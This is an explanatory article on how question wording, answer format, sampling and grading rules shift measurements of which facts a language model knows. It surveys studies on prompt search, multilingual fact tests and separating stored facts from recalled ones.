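# How Prompt Format and Question Wording Change the Measured Knowledge Boundary of a Language Model

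## What a knowledge boundary is and how it is measured

The knowledge boundary of a large language model is the division between the facts the model can supply from its parameters, under a stated test, and the facts it cannot. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one and repeats. A model that lacks a fact will often produce a fluent wrong answer anyway, an error that researchers call a hallucination. A system that could detect which questions fall outside the boundary could look up the answers or report that it lacks them.

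Researchers locate the boundary by asking the model questions. A model may answer a question correctly but miss it when the same question is reworded, comes with four answer options, or includes an added line about saying "I don't know". The prompt format is everything in the input except the fact asked about, including the type of answer wanted, the layout, the instructions and any examples. Because the measured boundary changes with the format, a figure such as "this model knows 60% of these facts" is incomplete unless the researchers say how they asked the questions.

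### Facts held in parameters

A model's parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The model stores a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" in numerical connections, not as a readable sentence. Patterns of activity inside the model, called features, represent things such as a first name or a landmark, and certain layers (feed-forward layers, or MLPs) link features to other features through fixed weights. When the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are active together, such a layer can add information that training tied to the pair. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes factual recall this way, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers tried to trace facts to these layers and edit them there.

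Behavioural evidence comes from closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search, tools or supplied documents. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which withheld documents to find out how much the parameters alone contain. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) worked with small models whose entire training text is public, so they could check whether the answer to each question appeared in it. On a set of real Google queries, a model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 0.8% of the questions whose answers they could not find in the training text, and to about 20% of those whose answers they found. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that occurred in more than fifty documents as for answers that occurred in only a handful. Even so, the model missed about four in five of the answers found in its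 training text, so exposure to a fact does not guarantee that a model can produce it.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The resulting models scored close to chance on closed-book questions, but when given a passage that contained the answer, they did as well as ordinary models of the same size or better. Recalling a fact is therefore separable from reading it in a passage, and a test of the knowledge boundary has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

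### One fact through a measurement

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether this fact falls within a model's knowledge boundary, a researcher has to make several decisions unrelated to Oasis.

The first choice in measuring a knowledge boundary is how to word the question. It can give the band and ask for the club, or give the club and ask for the band, and either version can be phrased in many ways. The second choice is the type of answer. The model can write a free-form answer with no options shown, or take a multiple-choice test, where it only has to pick the right answer from the options given.

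Studies also differ in what they put in the prompt besides the question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, and its prompt added only a line telling the model to answer concisely. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so each real question followed four example questions with their answers. Because the choice of examples changed the model's answers, the study used ten different sets of examples for each fact.

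Most systems pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the same prompt can yield Oasis on one run and The Smiths on the next. Because a single answer is only one sample from a distribution of possible answers, the studies here collect several. Aijaz and colleagues sampled eight answers per question at temperature 0.7, and Calderon and colleagues sampled eight at temperature 1. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 per fact, with one greedy answer and sixteen random ones for each of their ten sets of examples.

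The measured knowledge boundary depends on how answers are graded. Aijaz and colleagues used a program to check whether each response contained the expected answer. In a pilot with 200 facts, this method counted only 6 as known in English. When the researchers added alternative names and spellings to the list of accepted answers, the number rose to 30, although the model had not changed. Even with the longer list, their grader disagreed with another language model that compared meanings on between 4.6% and 13.4% of answers, depending on the model being tested. In most of these disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the other model accepted.

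Scoring also needs a rule for responses that are neither right nor wrong. Suppose that, of eight responses to a question, three are right, one is wrong, two are too vague to grade and two don't attempt an answer. Calderon and colleagues would exclude the last four and score the question 3/4, or 75%. Aijaz and colleagues would keep those four in the total and score it 3/8, or 37.5%, if none of them contains the expected answer. Such responses were rare in Calderon and colleagues' experiments (under 5%), but a prompt that invites "I don't know" could make them common.

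The last step is to label each fact. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact known if at least 75% of the samples are right, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight samples, a fact is known if six or more are right, weak if two to five are, and unknown if one or none is.

The rule is adapted from a more lenient one by Gekhman and colleagues. They counted a fact as known to some degree if even one of 170 answers was right, then graded the known facts by how often the greedy answers were right. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) gives the top grade only to facts that the model gets right every time and calls a fact unknown only if the model never gets it right. These choices matter most for facts near the boundary. If a model produces the right answer 1% of the time, and the draws are independent, 170 draws will include at least one success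 about 82% of the time, so the lenient rule will usually count the fact as known. The 75/25 rule with eight draws will call it unknown more than 99% of the time. Some of those rare successes must be luck. When Gekhman and colleagues asked what kind of work a man named Scott McGrew does, the model answered film director, actor and musician before one sample gave the right answer, journalist.

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can't be checked against any ground truth about what a model knows, but they had indirect support for theirs. After further training on other facts, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the unknown facts correctly, and in most training runs it answered more than 95% of the best-known ones correctly. The labels therefore track a real difference between facts, although the exact cutoffs are a convention.

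### Storage, retrieval and declining to answer

A model may fail the Oasis question because the fact is missing from its parameters. It may also have the fact but be unable to recall it with this prompt. Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when given text similar to that in which the fact first appeared, which is a less demanding test than answering questions about it. Or the model may be able to recall the fact with this prompt but decline to answer because its training or instructions made it cautious. Plain accuracy counts all three cases as the same failure. A correct answer is ambiguous too, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

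How often a model declines to answer can vary a good deal for reasons other than what it knows. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 said something like "I don't know" at least once in eight tries on 51.5% of the facts it failed in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it failed in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic. The hedging hid very little knowledge in this experiment, since hedged responses that contained the right answer accounted for at most 0.21% of the unknown facts. However, the prompt did not mention abstention, and the result may not carry over to prompts that do.

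Here, *abstention* means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined, while *policy refusal* means declining for reasons of safety or policy. The literature often uses one word for both. For example, the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusal because of potential harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. A model cannot give the phone number of a person who does not exist, and it should not give out a real person's private number. The replies in these two cases can look nearly identical, and a grader that does not distinguish them will count caution about privacy as a gap in knowledge.

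Policy refusals and abstentions are also partly alike inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of closely matched questions and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained to tell policy refusals from ordinary answers also identified abstentions with 80–86% accuracy. Those trained on abstentions identified policy refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance. An internal signal that accompanies declining to answer therefore does not necessarily indicate ignorance, so a test of knowledge should use only harmless questions or count policy refusals separately.

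### Ten facts asked four ways

To illustrate the effect of all these choices, suppose a researcher asks one model about ten facts, each in four ways, and grades one answer to each of the 40 prompts.

| Fact | Multiple choice | Free-form, plain | Free-form, worked examples | Free-form, told it may say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
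| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | abstains |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | abstains |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | abstains |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | abstains |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **6** | **5** | **6** | **4** |

Facts 1 to 3 are *prompt-agnostic knowledge*, which the model gets right under every form tested. Facts 4 to 7 are *prompt-sensitive knowledge*, which it gets right under some forms but not others. Facts 8 to 10 are *unanswerable knowledge*, which it gets right under none. The terms come from *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which places a fact inside the boundary if at least one way of asking succeeds. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey,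 added a distinction between an "outward" boundary, which includes what a model gets right in every form actually tested, and a "parametric" boundary, which includes whatever it could get right under some possible question.

The same forty answers give different estimates of how much this model knows. The boundary encloses 70% of the facts if the model must succeed on at least one form, and 30% if it must succeed on every form. A researcher who used only one form would report 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on the form.

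Two formats can also have the same total but differ in which facts the model gets right. Multiple choice and worked examples both give six right answers, but of the two, only multiple choice gives a right answer for fact 6, while fact 7 is right with worked examples and wrong with multiple choice. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" removes three of the five wrong answers that the plain form produced, but it also loses one right answer, fact 4. A score that counts only right answers includes that loss but not the drop in wrong answers.

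Adding a fifth way of asking can raise the any-success count and lower the every-form count, but it can't move either in the other direction. The gap between 30% and 70% can therefore only stay the same or widen as more forms are tested. Because both figures depend on which forms were used, neither means much without a list of them.

### The noise of asking twice

A grid with one answer per cell has a further weakness, which is that some of its differences may have nothing to do with format. *Resampling noise* is the variation that appears when a researcher runs the identical prompt again. Its size is easy to work out. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6, and the researcher takes eight independent samples. The fact earns the label known if six, seven or eight are right, and those outcomes have probabilities of 0.209, 0.090 and 0.017, about 32% in all. It comes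 out weak about 68% of the time and unknown a little under 1%. Two complete runs agree if both say known, both say weak or both say unknown:

0.315² + 0.676² + 0.009² ≈ 0.56

So the two runs disagree about 44% of the time, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

Most facts are more stable than that one. If the model is right 90% of the time, eight samples will label the fact known in 96% of runs. Aijaz and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the whole procedure on 5,004 facts with one model. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the facts first labelled unknown, 93.3% of those labelled known, and only 59.6% of those labelled weak. Prompt-sensitive facts are also likely to fall in the middle of the scale, so the labels are noisiest for the facts of most interest.

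Totals are much steadier than individual labels, because facts that drift up and facts that drift down roughly cancel. Calderon and colleagues found that with eight samples per question, the overall share of facts that a model got right more often than wrong was stable to within about half a percentage point. If the total shifts by five points after a change of format, and the test is large, the shift is unlikely to be resampling noise. A list of the particular facts that moved is less reliable, because some of them may have moved through resampling alone.

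The usual way of listing known facts, which is to keep those that a first run labels known, exaggerates the effect of a new format. Suppose a model gets each of a thousand facts right with probability 0.6, and a first run labels about 315 of them known. If the researcher retests only those 315 in a new format that makes no difference, about 68% will lose the label, and the format will appear to have destroyed two thirds of the model's knowledge. The remedy is to rerun the original prompt as well, on the same facts and with the same number of samples. Only a change larger than the one seen in that rerun is evidence about format.

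Reruns can remove the noise, but they cannot show whether 30% or 70% is the right figure. That depends on which boundary, if any, belongs to the model, and there are three views. The first is that the model has a boundary of its own, which a badly chosen question fails to find. The second is that the parameters contain many facts that only some questions retrieve, so what a model stores and what it can reliably answer must be measured separately. The third is that a boundary exists only relative to a way of asking, so the grid has four boundaries and none is more real than the others.

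## The view that each model has a boundary of its own

As the grid of ten facts illustrates, a score depends partly on which questions the tester chooses. Psychologists have long had this problem when testing people, and classical test theory deals with it by treating every observed score as a true score plus error, X = T + E, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises it. The first view of the knowledge boundary treats language models the same way. A model's parameters do not change between questions, so if it names the club where Oasis first played when asked one way and misses it when asked another, the fact cannot have left the parameters in between. On this view, the difference must be error in the test, which a better test would remove.

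### Evidence that the boundary belongs to the model

A model's parameter count limits how much it can store, however the questions are worded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put this capacity at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote roughly 1,400 questions, from easy to very obscure, whose answers a model cannot work out by reasoning, and tested 93 models of known size on them. The logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Scores would not follow size so closely if they depended mostly on wording. For any single model, however, a size estimate based on its score can be off by a factor of about three in either direction. Li also found that a cautious refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge.

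The labels researchers give to individual facts predict how quickly a model learns those facts in further training, as well as how it answers prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model further on an even mix of known and unknown facts, it learned the unknown ones substantially more slowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same labels to separate new facts that a model learns in further training from facts it already had.

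Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from poor grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve templates that varied the instructions and answer layout. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers graded the model by the probabilities it gave to the options. When another language model judged the written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. People also graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For 88% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates. That figure includes questions the model missed every time. The templates also left the content of each question unchanged, so the result is weak evidence about the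 effect of rewording.

### A formal definition

Jiang (2019) argued in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might retrieve more. Automatically discovered prompts raised accuracy on a set of fill-in-the-blank facts from 31.1% to 39.6%. Yin and colleagues then gave the view its first formal definition. On a web page about the work, they describe the knowledge boundary as a lens that sees "past the noise of prompt sensitivity".

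The definition starts with a fact k, the set Q of all the ways to ask about it, and the set A of accepted answers. P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The threshold ε (epsilon) is a number above 0.5 and no greater than 1. The three classes are then:

- **Prompt-agnostic knowledge:** P(a | q) > ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
- **Unanswerable knowledge:** P(a | q) < ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
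- **Prompt-sensitive knowledge:** every other fact.

A fact is still inside the boundary if the model succeeds on just one expression of it. Because ε is above 0.5, success means that the model gives the right answer more often than all other answers combined, so one lucky answer in 170 would not count.

Read literally, the definition of prompt-agnostic knowledge fails when a question has two accepted answers. For example, both "NYC" and "New York City" are correct answers to where the Empire State Building is. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5, and the fact cannot be prompt-agnostic however well the model knows it. A model that gave each answer 45% of the time under every wording would be right 90% of the time, but the definition would class the fact as unanswerable. Comparing the total probability of all accepted answers with ε would solve the problem.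 In their experiments, Yin and colleagues require only that the model produce one of the accepted answers.

The boundary is hard to measure in practice because there are almost endless ways to ask about a fact. A single success shows that a fact is inside the boundary, but a researcher would have to try every possible question to show that it is outside. Yin and colleagues therefore search for the best question for each fact. They require the search to keep the original question's meaning, including the subject and the relation asked about, and to mostly fail when the model lacks the fact. Without such limits, the search could put the answer in the question.

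### Searching for the best wording

The search is called projected gradient descent with constraints. A model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so a computer can work out which small changes make the right answer more probable. The search does not change the model's parameters.

1. The search starts with a question written by a person and converts it into embeddings.
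2. It runs the model and computes the answer loss L, which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. The answer may appear anywhere in the output, and L uses the position where its probability is highest. If there are several accepted answers, L uses the most probable one.
3. It adds a penalty R for changes in meaning. R is the distance between the activations that the current prompt and the original question produce in the model's last layer.
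4. It adds a second penalty δ for embeddings that are far from those of any real token, since most points in the space of embeddings correspond to no word at all.
5. It shifts the embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
6. If an embedding has come close enough to that of a real token, the search replaces it with that token's embedding. This is the projection step. Other embeddings stay where they are until the next round.

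The quantity that the search minimises is

Φ = L + λ₁R + λ₂δ

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. The search runs for up to 25 rounds, and for most questions it found its best prompt within 15.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on ParaRel, which has 328 wordings for 38 kinds of fact. A typical prompt is "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is", which the model has to complete with "Korean". As a control, they ran the same search on false statements from the CounterFact dataset, such as the claim that Adobe created IBM Connections. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model produced the target answer. "Any paraphrase" counts a fact if at least one of the ready-made wordings produced that answer.

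| Model | True facts, one wording | True facts, any paraphrase | True facts, searched prompt | False facts, one wording | False facts, any paraphrase | False facts, searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 9.27 | 18.18 | 47.68 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 23.23 | 40.78 | 55.95 | 1.39 | 3.75 | 4.82 |
| LLaMA2 (2023) | 34.43 | 54.78 | 71.36 | 1.32 | 3.30 | 3.41 |
| Vicuna (2023) | 34.19 | 54.97 | 69.63 | 1.40 | 3.36 | 3.50 |

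These models are small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters, and their scores are out of date, but the pattern is what one would expect if the first view is correct. A researcher who gave LLaMA2 one wording of each question would have found fewer than half of the facts that the search found. On KAssess, a larger collection of facts, the same three measurements gave 23.69%, 50.00% and 69.84%, while the false answers hardly changed.

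Yin and colleagues also asked models whether a statement was true or false. LLaMA2 answered "true" under at least one wording for 44.16% of the true statements in ParaRel and 36.46% of the false ones in CounterFact. Much of what this format measured was a tendency to say "true". Using more wordings would not remove this error, because it pushes the answers in one direction.

### Whether the search plants the answer

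A prompt search that uses the correct answer might find a prompt that reveals it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, had already shown that this happens with a related method. They searched for prompts that worked well on one set of facts and then tested them on other facts of the same kind. The accuracy of BERT, an early language model, was 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 48.6% with the prompts they found. Their search also found prompts that produced some correct answers from a network with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

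The prompts had picked up regularities in the facts. In the data used for the search, French was the answer to 60% of the questions about a person's native language, and Antarctica was the answer to 72% of those about continents. To estimate how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues set aside the facts that simple models could predict from such regularities. On the remaining facts, searched prompts still raised accuracy from 24.3% to 33.0%. Some of the improvement was therefore probably recall, although Zhong and colleagues caution that the remaining facts may also have been predictable in some other way. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) likewise left open whether better prompts bring new information into the test.

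This matters for Yin and colleagues' numbers because, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, ParaRel builds on LAMA, the set of facts that Zhong and colleagues used. A model that has never encountered Go Hyeon-jeong could guess from the name that she speaks Korean. In one respect, the objection applies more strongly to Yin and colleagues' search, because it looks for a separate prompt for each fact, with the answer for that fact as its target.

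Two controls show that Yin and colleagues' search cannot make a model say just anything. The main one uses false statements from CounterFact. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method with no penalty for changes in meaning, got LLaMA2 to produce 88.35% of the false answers. Yin and colleagues' search got it to produce 3.41%, barely more than the 3.30% for ordinary paraphrases. The second control uses questions about invented organisms, and the search never succeeded on these with any of the four models.

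This is weaker evidence about plausible answers. To make a model say that Adobe created IBM Connections, a prompt has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer IBM, which is in the product's name. A much smaller change is enough to produce a true answer that the model already rates as fairly likely. One of Yin and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. The search changed the prompt "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", whose answer is indigo, to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Yin and colleagues present the new prompt as one that helps the model to reason, but someone who knew nothing about the plant might also guess indigo after reading "natural dye". In another successful example, the search only replaced the word "The" with a marker for the start of a text, which gives no hint of the answer.

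Yin and colleagues had three students compare 200 searched prompts with the original questions. The students judged that the prompts kept the original meaning in 83.3% of cases for LLaMA2, and in between 80.5% and 86.2% for the other models. If the same share of LLaMA2's successful prompts kept their meaning, discarding the other successes would lower its result from 71.36% to about 59%. This correction is too strict, because some of the discarded facts would also have succeeded with an ordinary paraphrase. The corrected result would still be slightly above the 54.78% that LLaMA2 achieved with paraphrases alone.

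The hardest result to accept is GPT-2's, which rose from 9.27% with one wording to 47.68% with the search. Yin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 had learned a fair amount but was overly sensitive to wording. The controls give this some support, since GPT-2's score on false facts stayed below 3%, and even the harsh correction would leave its score at about 38%. But the penalty for changing a question's meaning relies on the activations of the model under test, and a weak model's activations may not reliably show whether two questions mean the same thing. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning is more likely to change with GPT-2. Running their search on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did with BERT, would help to show how much of the increase came from guessable answers.

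Yin and colleagues take a model's best result across wordings, which makes sense only if a wording can hide knowledge the model has but can almost never make it seem to know something it doesn't. If both errors were possible, the natural remedy would be to average over many wordings. The assumption fails where guessing is easy. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing a fact under each of nine wordings, and the guesses were independent, it would succeed at least once 37% of the time.

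### The same prompt across five models

Aijaz and colleagues (November 2026) offer a different kind of evidence for the first view. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about all 791,060 of their facts in a single plain format and looked for structure in the failures, rather than searching for the best question. A language model wrote each question in Arabic and in English without translating one into the other. They based each fact's label on eight answers per model and language.

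The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among facts from the most-read tenth of the articles, the share was at least 58% for every model. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the grader was more often too strict than too lenient.

Aijaz and colleagues compared the gaps in different models using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For models from different families, the unknown sets had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.91. The known sets overlapped much less, at 0.16 to 0.61.

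These numbers need a baseline because large sets overlap a good deal by chance. Suppose that two models each miss 90% of the facts, independently of each other. Both miss 81% and at least one misses 99%, so their unknown sets overlap by 0.81/0.99, or about 0.82. Their known sets, with 10% of the facts each, would overlap by only 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated the baseline for each pair and found that in Arabic the unknown sets overlapped by 0.07 to 0.29 more than chance. The overlap between known sets was five to twelve times the chance level. In relative terms, then, knowledge was shared more strongly than ignorance, despite the paper's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*.

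The sets of unknown facts are nevertheless similar enough to be useful. A fact that was unknown to one model was also unknown to a model from another family 76–99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that every fact was unknown to the second model. Within the Gemma-4 family, 98% of the facts unknown to the 31-billion-parameter model were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter one. One would expect this nesting if a larger model could store the same facts as a smaller one and some more.

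Aijaz and colleagues suggest that models share gaps because their training texts have the same gaps. That would make the boundary a product of training, as the first view holds. But all five models also answered the same questions. If a question was unclear or its list of accepted answers was too short, every model would tend to fail it, and the failures would look like shared ignorance. When 1,500 expected answers were checked against the sentences they came from, no sentence contradicted its answer, but 12.1% did not fully settle it. The researchers attribute this to sentences that were too short, not to wrong answers.

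### Whether the unknown facts are missing

A fact labelled unknown might still be in the model's parameters, even if this prompt doesn't retrieve it. Aijaz and colleagues argue that most unknown facts are missing from the parameters, because the model gave no right answer in eight samples for 91–98% of them. Eight failures are weak evidence about a single fact, since a model that is right 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row in 43% of cases. The results are more informative across hundreds of thousands of facts. If most unknown facts had a 10% success rate, about 57% of those facts would have had at least one right answer, but only 2–9% of all unknown facts did.

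Longer reasoning did not greatly increase the share of facts counted as known. When Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering, that share rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. In a test of gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 facts, high reasoning effort used about twenty times as many tokens as low effort and raised the share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. Those figures leave out many answers that the model did not finish within its token limit, so the gain from high effort may be overstated.

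These results show that the answers are very hard to get with one prompt, but they don't show that the answers are absent. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three other models. They also trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some facts that look missing after eight samples may therefore have left a trace in the model's activations that a classifier can use.

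Aijaz and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of three models just before the first word of the answer. They measured the probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen known fact higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

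The probe's best AUC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58 and article popularity at most 0.60, so these alone don't explain the probe's scores. Leaving out the weak facts and any unknown fact with even one right answer also made the test easier, because facts near the boundary would be harder to separate.

Aijaz and colleagues take the probe as further evidence that the facts are missing. But a model that had stored a fact and could not retrieve it with this prompt might well be in a different internal state from one about to answer correctly, and the probe would detect that difference too. They acknowledge that they can't tell missing facts from failed retrieval, and argue that the gap is real in practice either way.

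### Eight samples are not eight prompts

The most direct way to test whether a boundary is stable is to measure it again. When Aijaz and colleagues reran their test on Gemma-4-12B, almost all the unknown labels stayed the same, but only about 60% of the weak ones did. This suggests that the unknown side of the boundary is very stable when the prompt does not change. Their other figures for the same model imply that when one answer in Arabic was right, a second answer to the same question was right about 81% of the time.

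However, all of those repeats used the same wording and instruction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that gives each source of error its own term, to explain why this matters. A prompt that suits one item and not another will do so on every run. Agreement between runs therefore shows how reliable the result is only for that prompt and that model.

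As a made-up example, suppose that the prompt contributes a variance of 0.04 to the score for a fact, and that random sampling contributes 0.16 per answer. Eight answers to one prompt leave an error variance of 0.04 + 0.16/8 = 0.06. The same number of answers spread over eight prompts leaves 0.04/8 + 0.16/8 = 0.025. With a single prompt, no number of samples can bring the error variance below 0.04. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* adds that someone has to decide which prompts are acceptable, and that statistics cannot settle this. This is awkward for the first view, because a true score is relative to some set of questions, and the model's parameters do not specify that set.

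Language was the only substantial change to the questions in Aijaz and colleagues' main experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the unknown share was 75.2% in Arabic and 67.2% in English. For Gemma-4-31B, the known share was 12.9% in Arabic and 17.0% in English. Yin and colleagues' rule places a fact inside a model's boundary even if the model can supply it in only one of the two languages, so testing in either language alone gives too low a figure. The differences in the totals are small compared with LLaMA2's increase from 34% to 55% with paraphrases, but totals do not show how many individual facts moved between known and unknown.

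Abstention varied far more with language. Llama-3.1's rate of hedging on unknown facts was about ten times as high in Arabic as in English. The rates in Arabic and English were 70.1% and 21.4% for Qwen3.6-35B, and 5.5% and 0.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Each model's parameters were the same in both languages, so if a model does have one boundary of its own, its abstention rate is a poor guide to where that boundary lies.

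## The view that facts are stored but only some questions reach them

The first view divides facts into those a model knows and those it doesn't. According to the second view, this division is too simple, because a model may store a fact but produce it only when the prompt resembles the text in which the fact first appeared. The model may then answer all questions about a stored fact or only some of them. More training text can supply a missing fact, but it may do little for one that the model already stores and can't recall.

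### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to measure separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall that fact when asked. The test has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. In the first, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", and has to continue it. In the second, the same text comes before a question about the bassist's name. Four more questions test knowledge without the article. Two direct questions ask for Bobby Paterson, and two reverse questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording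 and the other is closer to how a person might ask. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, which here means any intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Eight answers to every question gave about 4.5 million answers in all. If g(q) is the share of a question's gradable answers that are right, the two definitions are:

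- **A model encodes a fact** if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking.
- **A model knows a fact** if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions.

Together, the definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for four models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B |
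|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts. These models fail to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2 does worse, encoding 92% of the facts and failing to recall 18% even with thinking. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored far more facts but could not reliably recall many of the added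 ones.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, and as known if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model passes each test 90% of the time and the results are independent. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, which would reduce the effect, but some of the gap between storage and recall would appear even if the model had no recall problem.

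The same arithmetic affects the finding on rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most-visited pages and 63.3% from the least-visited, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mainly hard to recall, not to store. However, requiring four successes will magnify any difference in difficulty, and requiring only one will shrink it.

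The article text could also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues chose facts whose answers were hard to guess from the preceding text, and Gemma3-1B received the same text but encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text doesn't simply give the answers away. A larger model may still guess better than a small one. A control with false or invented facts, like the one Yin and colleagues used for their prompt search, would measure the difference.

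### Reverse questions and rewording

Comparing direct and reverse questions is fairer, because there are two of each. In free-form answers, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse in reverse, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

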